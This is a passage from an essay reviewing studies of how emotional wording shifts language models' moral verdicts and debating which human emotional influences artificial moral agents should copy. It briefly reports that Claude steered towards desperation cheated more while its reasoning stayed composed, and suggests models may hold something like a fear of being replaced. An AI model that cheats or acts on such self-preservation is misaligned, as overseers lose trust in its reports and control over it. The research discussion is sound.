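| Qwen-3-8B | 52% | 40% | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 51% | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 42% | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26% | 44% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26% | 50% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18% | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 58% | 3% | 4% |

Gemini 3 Flash had some of the smallest average shifts in the everyday situations, but here it had the highest collapse rate of any model under negative emotions. Across the models, negative emotions lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones, narrowing the gap between them. This may be partly because the unreasonable claims started with lower ratings and had less room to fall.

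The collapse rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. Any reduction in the gap counts as a collapse, however small, so if the extra words moved ratings at random, the gap might shrink in up to about half of the sets. Saim and Jiang did not include a version with an unemotional phrase added, which would have shown how often extra words alone shrink the gap.

Flips are better evidence of instability, although the printed formula doesn't count only harmful reversals. It counts a tie as a flip, because a gap of zero has a different sign from a positive one. It also counts cases where a model that first preferred the unreasonable claims comes to prefer the reasonable ones. The rate of harmful reversals may therefore be lower than the flip rate of 3% to 20%.

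### Is a shift a distortion?

Valdesolo and DeSteno's comedy clip changed the mood of the people making the judgment. In Saim and Jiang's experiment, the emotion belongs to the person in the story, so it is one of the facts of the case. A model could respond to it as a careful human judge would, without being in an emotion-like state itself.

Saim and Jiang wanted emotions that weren't directly tied to the act, but one of their four templates begins "Out of [emotion]", which makes the emotion a motive for the act. A father who cuts off his daughter's internet out of compassion is presumably trying to protect her, while one who does it out of anger may be trying to hurt her. Remorse can also be evidence, since someone who regrets an act is less likely to repeat it. A model whose ratings stayed the same for all these fathers would be ignoring relevant facts.

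This defence works less well for the contrast sets. An anniversary is an equally good reason to expect dinner whether the woman feels sad or joyful. Her emotion might change our opinion of her, but it shouldn't make having cheated a better reason than having a birthday. The flips are therefore stronger evidence of distortion than the larger shifts in the everyday situations.

The instructions may also have enlarged the shifts. The prompt included all three versions together, with instructions to consider how much acceptability changes "with emotions added" and to write a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. This setup could easily suggest that emotion ought to matter. A user who describes a single case gives no such hint, so the shifts might be smaller in ordinary use.

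Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's small shifts reflect robustness or insensitivity to relevant emotional cues. They can't tell from their data because they didn't separate emotions that should change a verdict from those that shouldn't.

### Four annotators

Saim and Jiang conclude that people's judgments don't shift systematically as the models' do, and they call the difference an alignment gap. They base this conclusion on four annotators, who each rated three versions of 100 situations. The table shows how far each annotator's average rating moved from the neutral version.

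| Annotator | Change with positive emotions | Change with negative emotions |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Second | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| Third | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | +0.08 | +0.85 |
| All four | +0.20 | +0.25 |

On average, negative emotions raised the human ratings by 0.25, but without the fourth annotator the rise would be only 0.04. Like most models, the first annotator gave higher ratings when the emotions were positive and lower ratings when they were negative. The four annotators are too few, and differ too much, to show how people in general respond.

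The annotators did agree with the models about remorse, which raised all four models' ratings. Saim and Jiang accept that this effect may reflect how people think about remorse. If so, a model that ignored remorse would judge less like people do, and its lower shift score would be misleading.

### When the emotion is the victims' suffering

A larger comparison with people comes from Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. They then changed the dilemma in one of three ways:

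- The consequentialist version spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes.
- The emotional version describes the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, such as the hostages' terrified screams.
- The relational version makes the hostages the decision-maker's own family.

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The consequentialist version had the strongest effect on most of them. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, willingness rose by 8.3 points with the consequentialist version, 10.5 with the emotional one and 12.2 with the relational one.

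Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether the dilemmas that shifted people's judgments most also shifted each model's judgments most. For the emotional versions, the correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.61. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation needs to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only two of the 22 models had one that high. The mostly weak correlations may be due as much to the survey as to the models. Each person saw one of the four versions of each dilemma, so each version had only about 33 respondents. With so few, chance alone could easily move a single dilemma's result by 12 points, which is more than the average effect of emotion.

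Individual dilemmas show larger differences. In one about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the choice of some GPT and Claude models. In dilemmas about assisted death, descriptions of agony changed people's judgments but not those of most models. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the models' lack of change to rigid safety training.

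Whether a model should respond to such descriptions depends on what they add to the case. Anyone can assume that hostages are terrified, so describing their screams mainly makes the case more vivid. Mentioning sleepless nights, however, adds a harm that the original dilemma may not have implied. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control for morally irrelevant changes, so their figures can't show whether models responded to new facts or to vivid language.

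Sauter and Schirmer's flip rate is the share of dilemmas in which the preferred action changes, unlike Saim and Jiang's flip, which concerns the order of two groups of claims. A rise from 48% to 52% in how often a model breaks the rule counts as a flip, but a rise from 5% to 45% doesn't, although it is ten times as large. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also report how many dilemmas start within ten points of an even split. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few such dilemmas but still reversed many choices, so near-even splits don't explain their flips.

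### Steering the response to suffering

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control this sensitivity in Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the model's internal activity on each neutral dilemma from its activity on the emotional version, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to cases where emotion had made the model more willing to break the rule. They used the resulting direction to steer the model on 32 dilemmas they hadn't used to find it, at strengths from −5 to 5.

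Each unit of steering strength changed the emotional shift by about 2.6 percentage points. Without steering, the fitted shift was 2.4 points, so a strength of about −1 would cancel it. At −5, the model would break the rule about 11 points less often than it would without any mention of the suffering. Strong steering therefore replaces one bias with another instead of making the model neutral. It also lowered scores on tests of general ability by up to three points.

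Because of how Sauter and Schirmer weighted the cases, the direction may partly represent a willingness to break rules rather than emotion specifically. Adding it to the neutral dilemmas, which described no emotion, also increased rule-breaking. The emotion vectors in the research on Claude are less open to this objection because they came from stories about emotions, without reference to any moral choice.

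### Emotions that should make no difference

To find distortions, researchers need emotions with no bearing on the case. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 images for this purpose. A third were positive (such as a pleasant picnic), a third neutral (such as getting ready for work) and a third negative (such as a foul smell). The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties. In one set of tests, the model received one of the short texts, followed by the word "Later" and a moral choice.

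Some of these choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, had an obvious answer. In these cases, Llama-3.2-3B was about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action after reading negative texts than after reading no extra text. But the largest difference between negative and neutral texts in any model was nine points, so most of Llama's drop came from adding text at all. Lin and colleagues' tests with random vectors showed a similar problem with steering.

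Emotion had a larger effect when models judged other people's behaviour. Negative texts made Gemma-3-4B 48 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong compared with no text, and 53 points more likely compared with neutral texts. For longer stories from the same kind of Reddit forum that Saim and Jiang used, the texts still changed verdicts, but not in a consistent direction.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger in some of them. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help much in the one model that Shaw and colleagues tested with it. After a text about a messy roommate, that model reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood and considered how this would affect the user's decision. It seems to have predicted what a person in that mood would do instead of working out what the person should do, which would make its moral judgments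 more like people's but less stable.

Most of these models were small. GPT-4.1, the most capable one tested, was consistently less affected. Shaw and colleagues also point out that moral irrelevance is subjective, so some of their texts may have been relevant.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) cite this experiment among recent findings that they think overstate models' weaknesses. They asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, then compared the lists with those philosophers had written for the same dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89% of the philosophers' points, while its ordinary answers covered 71%. So a model may recognise a consideration and still leave it out of its answer.

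A model can identify the relevant moral considerations and still give unstable verdicts, because irrelevant text can affect how it weighs them. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the considerations the philosophers raised, but the model whose moral choices changed by 30 points in the distractor test was also called Llama 3.2 3B.

### A model's report of its own emotion

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asked models about their own emotions rather than those of people in the text. In the study's game, one player divides 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points can give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The observer gains nothing by doing this, so the choice sets a norm of fairness against self-interest. The study compared 1,159 people with four models, each of which played 1,017 characters based on real participants.

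The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models tended to accept an equal split but punish even a split of 16 to 14, and the cost affected their decisions less. As punishing became more expensive, emotion had less influence on people's decisions to punish but more influence on those of the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

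Both people and models punished more when they were asked to report emotion before choosing. Liu and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that models use emotion to decide. It shows that the question affected the choice, but the question may simply have suggested that an emotional response was appropriate. To check whether any question would have the same effect, they gave another group a maths problem, and that group punished less. They report the result of this check only for people.

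The cost comparison is also less informative than it looks, because a point was worth 0.01 yuan to the human participants and nothing to a model. Giving little weight to the loss of imaginary points may be sensible, so it doesn't show that a model would ignore serious losses to a user.

### What a fair test needs

None of these four experiments can tell a model that ignores irrelevant emotion from one that ignores all emotion. A fair test would use matched versions of the same case, some with an emotion that should affect the verdict and some with one that shouldn't. The father's case could have five versions:

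| Version | Added to the case | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | – |
| Repeat | nothing, but the model rates it again | no |
| Neutral text | a neighbour was painting a fence that morning | no |
| Irrelevant emotion | a neighbour was furious about a parking fine that morning | no |
| Relevant emotion | the father was angry that his daughter had beaten him at chess | yes |

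The repeat measures random variation, and the neutral text measures the effect of adding words. The irrelevant anger has to belong to the neighbour because a father furious about the fine might be taking it out on his daughter, which would make his anger relevant. A robust model would change its verdict only in the last row, and a model that ignored emotion wouldn't change it in any row. Each version needs a separate conversation, with no instruction to think about emotion.

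To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 65% in a single dilemma, researchers would need about 370 people per version. They would need far fewer for an average over many dilemmas, but still many more than four.

The results should include reversals, average shifts, and the number of verdicts that were initially close. The CNI model's four versions of each dilemma could then help explain the shifts.

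Finally, researchers need to run the test on current models. All the models in the four emotion experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the more capable ones usually changed their judgments less. Zhu and Lazar used newer models, including GPT-5.4, but didn't test how emotional text affects the models' judgments.

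## Which emotional influences should an artificial moral agent copy?

The five versions of the father's case can test an agent only after someone has decided that the father's anger should change the verdict and the neighbour's shouldn't. Whether an emotion should affect the verdict is easy to decide for anger about a parking fine, but harder for horror at pushing a stranger off a footbridge or a nurse's fondness for one patient. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about how far to trust such emotions.

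### Emotion as moral knowledge

Roeser (2020), in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, rejects the idea that emotion and reason are opposed. She holds that a moral emotion is both a feeling and a judgment, and that moral knowledge requires empirical knowledge to get the facts right, logic to argue consistently, and emotion to notice which facts matter morally and what they mean to people. Each of these can go wrong, and Roeser doesn't think emotion is by definition the least reliable.

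She gives the example of a racist who denies that all people have equal worth and argues coherently from that premise. Arguments may not change his mind, but compassion might. Similarly, an agent with a badly chosen norm weight can add up its scores perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict.

Madeleine Hayenhjelm, one of the critics Roeser answers, objects that an emotion can only respond to a case as someone presents it, so the description determines what seems important. In Sauter and Schirmer's dilemma, for example, the description includes the hostages' screams. Roeser replies that abstract reasoning is also limited, because someone who reasons from a distance may not understand how events affect people. She wants people to check their emotions by reflecting on them and hearing other points of view.

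Roeser's account concerns emotions that people feel, so it doesn't show that a variable called "fear" gives a robot moral insight. But an emotion-like state could still help an agent notice dangers, such as the Tylenol overdose that activated Claude's "terrified" vector. That would be useful even if the state didn't affect how much the danger counts. Her argument therefore gives designers more reason to let emotion bring norms to an agent's attention than to let it change the norms' weights. Roeser also thinks that feeling torn can reveal a real dilemma, and an agent could treat conflicting emotion-like states as a reason to ask a person.

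### Would an agent without emotion be a psychopath?

A common objection to unemotional robots is that they could follow rules but would resemble psychopaths. The philosopher Peter Singer describes patients who had suffered brain damage early in life and who lied, stole and acted violently without remorse.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. A person without remorse still has selfish desires, which make the lack of remorse dangerous, whereas a robot has only the goals its designers or training gave it. In the CNI experiment, people who scored high on psychopathy were insensitive to norms, but a designer can give a norm a large weight without giving the agent any emotion. For example, the obedient agents in Tzeng and colleagues' simulation had no emotions and always queued.

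The objection is stronger where nobody has written a rule. If a patient cries out during a procedure that the rules permit, a robot that doesn't respond to distress will carry on. The robot needs some sensitivity to distress, though a norm about stopping when someone is in pain could provide it.

Coeckelbergh (2009) argues that an agent's performance matters morally and its intentional state does not. He later suggested, along similar lines, that robots might learn to appear emotional and fully moral even if they have no feelings. Human morality already depends on appearances, because people can't inspect one another's minds.

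This may explain why people would accept such a robot, but a convincing appearance doesn't ensure that the robot treats them well. Some psychopaths are charming, which makes them more dangerous. When researchers steered Claude towards desperation, it cheated more, though its reasoning sometimes stayed composed. Coeckelbergh's standard is more demanding if "performance" includes what an agent does when nobody is watching. A robot that apologised movingly after every wrong dose but kept making the same mistake would then fail it.

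### Values that grow from an agent's own needs

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose that robots develop their own morality. They object to fixed laws, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human, because a robot could apply them reliably only if it perfectly understood the rules, the situation and the consequences. They would instead give the robot bodily needs, modelled with internal variables and simulated hormones, and let it learn right and wrong among people, somewhat as a child does.

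In the main example, a robot sees one person hit another, who cries out. The robot should recognise the harm, work out who caused it, and enter a state such as anger or compassion. That state should lead it to reproach the attacker and possibly step in.

The model of emotion starts from four states. Hope is the expectation of something good, and fear is the expectation of something bad. Frustration follows when the good thing doesn't happen, and relief when the bad thing doesn't. Hope and relief count as positive, and fear and frustration as negative. Pride is the expectation of a social reward such as admiration, and shame is the expectation of a social punishment such as scorn.

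If shame is only expected punishment, what a robot is ashamed of depends on what the people around it punish. A robot that learned among care workers who mocked each other for fussing over patients would become ashamed of fussing. Escaping punishment is also a problem. Suppose the robot neglects a patient and expects scorn, but nobody notices. Its fear gives way to relief, which counts as a positive emotion, and if the robot learns from that relief, neglect becomes more attractive. People may well learn bad habits this way too, but that is no reason to build the process into a robot.

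A robot that grows up with needs and social emotions has a motive to care what others think, and that motive can support bad norms as well as good ones. The agents in Anagnou and colleagues' simulation came to support whatever limit their group enforced. Balkenius and colleagues expect robots with different histories to behave differently, and see this as a way to compare moral principles by experiment. Such differences are useful in a laboratory, but a hospital could hardly accept them among its robots.

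### Discounting some intuitions

Joshua Greene, who proposed the dual-process account of moral judgment, trusts emotion less than Roeser does, but thinks good moral judgment needs both emotion and conscious reasoning. *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2013) compares the moral brain to a camera. Emotional reactions are like the automatic settings, efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning is like the manual mode, flexible but inefficient.

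*Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) sets out Greene's argument that when a problem is unfamiliar, we should rely more on conscious reasoning than on automatic emotion. On Greene's dual-process account, that means trusting consequentialist judgments more than deontological ones. Dale criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, which is also hard to apply to machines. For centuries doctors have had to decide whether to break a patient's confidence, but none had a robot's access to the patient's every step, so it is unclear whether the robot's problem counts as familiar.

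Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could harm each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we developed an immediate emotional reaction to this kind of violence. We have no such reaction to throwing a switch. If this is why people object to the push, Singer questions whether anything justifies their different answers.

He acknowledges that Greene's data alone can't prove any moral view. The argument depends mainly on a further premise, that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills at close range or from a distance. If that is true, designers should discount distance even if people came to care about it through calm reasoning. The emotional origin of people's concern with distance is an objection to it only if the premise holds. Without such a premise, explaining where an intuition came from can't discredit it, since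 compassion for an injured child also has an evolutionary history.

Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, also dispute the psychology. In an earlier experiment with a revised set of dilemmas, their team found that people answered quickly when they firmly refused or firmly accepted a sacrifice, and slowly only when their answers fell in between. This held whether or not the harm was "personal", as in the footbridge case. Christensen and Gomila take slow answers as a sign of conflict, which needn't involve reasoning about consequences. They also cite an experiment by Ugazio and colleagues in which disgust made people refuse more sacrifices and anger made them accept more.

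The evidence still supports part of Greene's account, because people refused more often in dilemmas they found more arousing. The anger result is also uncertain, because Gawronski and colleagues found no significant effect of anger. But if emotion can lead people either to refuse or to accept, a designer who treats only refusals as emotional will fail to correct for emotion's influence on acceptances.

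It is therefore better to discount the influence of a particular feature of the situation than to discount a whole emotion. The designer asks what an emotion-like state responds to and whether that should matter. In a talk reported by the Association for Psychological Science, Greene discussed how people feel less need to help someone on the other side of the world than someone suffering in front of them. A care robot that copied this tendency might comfort the resident beside it and ignore one calling from another corridor. Its concern for the first resident would be reasonable, but the strength of that concern should not depend on how close the resident is.

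### Two trolleys at once

Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, tested what happens when people have to compare two dilemmas instead of judging one. They divided 300 people recruited online into three groups. One group could divert a runaway boxcar from three workers onto a track where it would kill one. Another could save five workers by opening a trap door that would drop a large man in front of the boxcar, killing him.

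The third group faced both situations at once, with time to use only one switch. Dropping the man would leave four people dead in total, diverting would leave six, and doing nothing would leave eight.

| Situation | Drop | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop case alone | 41% | – | 59% |
| Divert case alone | – | 75% | 25% |
| Both together | 45% | 18% | 37% |

Diverting was much more popular than dropping when people saw only one case, and much less popular when they saw both. No fixed set of norm weights can produce this pattern. If 75% accept diverting and only 41% accept dropping, at least 34% must accept diverting but refuse dropping. Those people prefer diverting to doing nothing, and doing nothing to dropping. With fixed weights, at least 34% of the group that saw both cases would therefore have chosen to divert, but only 18% did.

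Barak-Corren and Bazerman repeated the comparison with new participants, asking one group what they would do and another what they should do. The same calculation predicts that at least 46% of the first group and at least 35% of the second would choose to divert, but 23% and 19% did. Within each group, the figures being compared come from different people, so chance accounts for some of the gap, but the gap is large in all three comparisons.

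People who chose to do nothing then had to pick one of the switches. In the "would" version, 19 of 30 chose to drop the man and 9 to divert. A further experiment asked how moral each act was. Diverting scored 6.0 out of 10 and dropping 5.0 when participants judged them separately. When participants judged them together, they rated dropping as better, but only by 0.45 on a scale where 5 meant "much better".

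The experiment can't show that the original difference was an emotional mistake that comparison corrected. Barak-Corren and Bazerman didn't measure emotion, and they used a trap door to avoid the physical contact of the push. The remaining difference between the cases is that the dropped man's death is the means of saving the others, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect.

Philosophers have long defended the distinction between harming someone as a means and harming someone as a side effect. Greene suspects that it reflects the limits of human thinking rather than a deep moral truth. Singer offers a counterexample based on the trolley problem. The side track loops back towards the five people, and only the body of a large stranger on the loop will stop the trolley. Most people would still throw the switch, although this uses the stranger as a means.

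Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that the shift occurs because comparison makes people look for a principle they can easily state. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, while "do no intended harm" is harder. This would explain why comparison divided people between dropping the man and doing nothing, rather than making them all utilitarians. But a principle that is hard to state can still be right.

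They also describe two other experiments that point in different directions. In the first, employers who judged job candidates one at a time favoured men for maths tasks and women for verbal tasks, but those who compared candidates side by side chose on performance, so comparison clearly helped. In the second, people judged two job offers. One paid $75,000 to everyone with similar credentials, and the other paid them $85,000 but paid others with similar credentials $95,000. People rated the equal offer higher when they judged the offers separately but preferred the higher salary when they saw both. Being paid less than one's equals may be a real injustice, so comparing the offers could have drawn attention away from something important.

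If a difference between verdicts fades when the cases are compared, designers have a reason to check whether it was justified, but no proof that it wasn't. They could run an agent on related cases both separately and together, and have people review any verdict that changes.

### Why copying people and removing emotion both need a defence

An agent's resemblance to people, or human fidelity, is a reason to approve of it only if people judge well in the respects it copies. Singer similarly argues that the purpose of a moral theory is to work out what we ought to do, not to explain why we think as we do. For instance, someone may have strong views on euthanasia because of a religion they no longer believe in, and an agent that learned from them would copy those views without the religious beliefs behind them.

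Designers still need some human judgments to check an agent against. The philosopher John Rawls recommended adjusting principles and considered judgments until they fit together. Singer objects to this method if it protects our intuitions from criticism, but accepts a version that lets us reject any of them. If designers used that version, a close match with human judgments would be some evidence that an agent is right, but a good argument could outweigh it.

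Ronald Arkin has argued that military robots might behave better than soldiers because they would lack fear and anger. A frightened soldier may shoot before being sure of the target, while a robot that doesn't need to protect itself can wait. The argument is strong, but it covers only two emotions in one kind of work. Arkin didn't extend it to guilt, which he added to his own robot in the ethical adaptor. Language models may also have learned from human text something like a fear of being replaced, so their developers can't avoid it just by not programming it.

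The starting weights may already reflect people's emotions. Suppose designers set the care robot's weights by surveying people just after a frightening news report about falls, and the respondents' fear raised the harm-prevention weight by 20%, from 0.4 to 0.48. The weights would reflect that fear even though the robot has no fear variable. If the designers later added a fear-like state, it would need to raise the harm-prevention weight by only 25% to match confidentiality at 0.6, instead of the 50% needed from 0.4.

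To remove the 20%, designers would have to know how large it was and decide that it was a distortion. The news report may have taught people about a real danger that they had underestimated. Designers could instead choose weights from a moral theory rather than survey data, but a theory that counts only deaths would have the agent push the man off the footbridge. Both approaches require someone to make a moral decision, which is harder to notice when the agent has no emotion.

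### Four purposes

How closely an agent should copy people depends on what it is for. An agent built to simulate people should also copy their mistakes. A simulated crowd in a fire drill should panic if real crowds do, and simulated versions of Barak-Corren and Bazerman's participants should change their judgments when shown both trolley cases. Researchers may set the weights if they fit them to data and test them on new people. They shouldn't reuse weights from a simulation, such as Pontier and colleagues' model of offenders, to give advice.

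An assistant that acts for a user should follow the user's settled values more closely than a passing mood. A user who is furious with a supplier, for example, may not want the assistant to cancel the contract right away. The user can set most of the weights, perhaps by comparing pairs of cases instead of choosing numbers. But they shouldn't control the weights of norms that protect other people, such as a driver's duty to slow down in heavy rain.

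A care robot should copy only some of the ways emotion influences a human carer. It should notice fear that a patient hasn't mentioned, as a good carer does, but it has no reason to copy a carer's favouritism or end-of-shift irritability. Competent patients should have most say over matters that mainly affect them. A patient who wants to keep their risk of falling private can reasonably give confidentiality a high weight, even if relatives would prefer otherwise. Professionals and the law can set limits, for example in emergencies when the patient can't decide.

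Copying human emotional influences faithfully matters least when an agent acts on its own judgment and others bear the consequences. Christensen and Gomila describe a German case from 2002, in which a kidnapper refused to say where he had hidden an 11-year-old boy. A senior police officer, fearing that the boy would freeze to death, ordered a threat of torture. The threat worked, but the boy was already dead, and a court found the officer and a colleague guilty. Many people sympathise with the officers, but they might not want an artificial agent to let fear for a victim override the prohibition on torture. The officers made one exception and were held accountable for it, whereas thousands of copies of an agent could make the same exception whenever a case looked desperate.

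In such work, an emotion-like state could reasonably make the agent recheck the situation, search for another option or call a person, but it shouldn't change the weights. The developer shouldn't set those weights alone. Roeser argues for including laypeople in decisions about risky technology because they raise concerns about fairness and autonomy that experts' calculations often leave out. Hayenhjelm prefers a democratic argument that a decision is legitimate only if it includes the people it affects. Both arguments support giving a say to the people who may be harmed, through a body that can hear objections and revise the weights.

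A single language model may, in quick succession, write dialogue for a jealous character, draft an angry user's email, comfort someone and delete files as a programming agent. Jealousy is useful in the dialogue but should not influence the decision to delete files, and the same network handles both tasks. Designers of hand-built agents can store separate weights for each purpose. Developers of language models have to train the model to recognise which purpose it is serving, then test whether emotion from one task affects the next.
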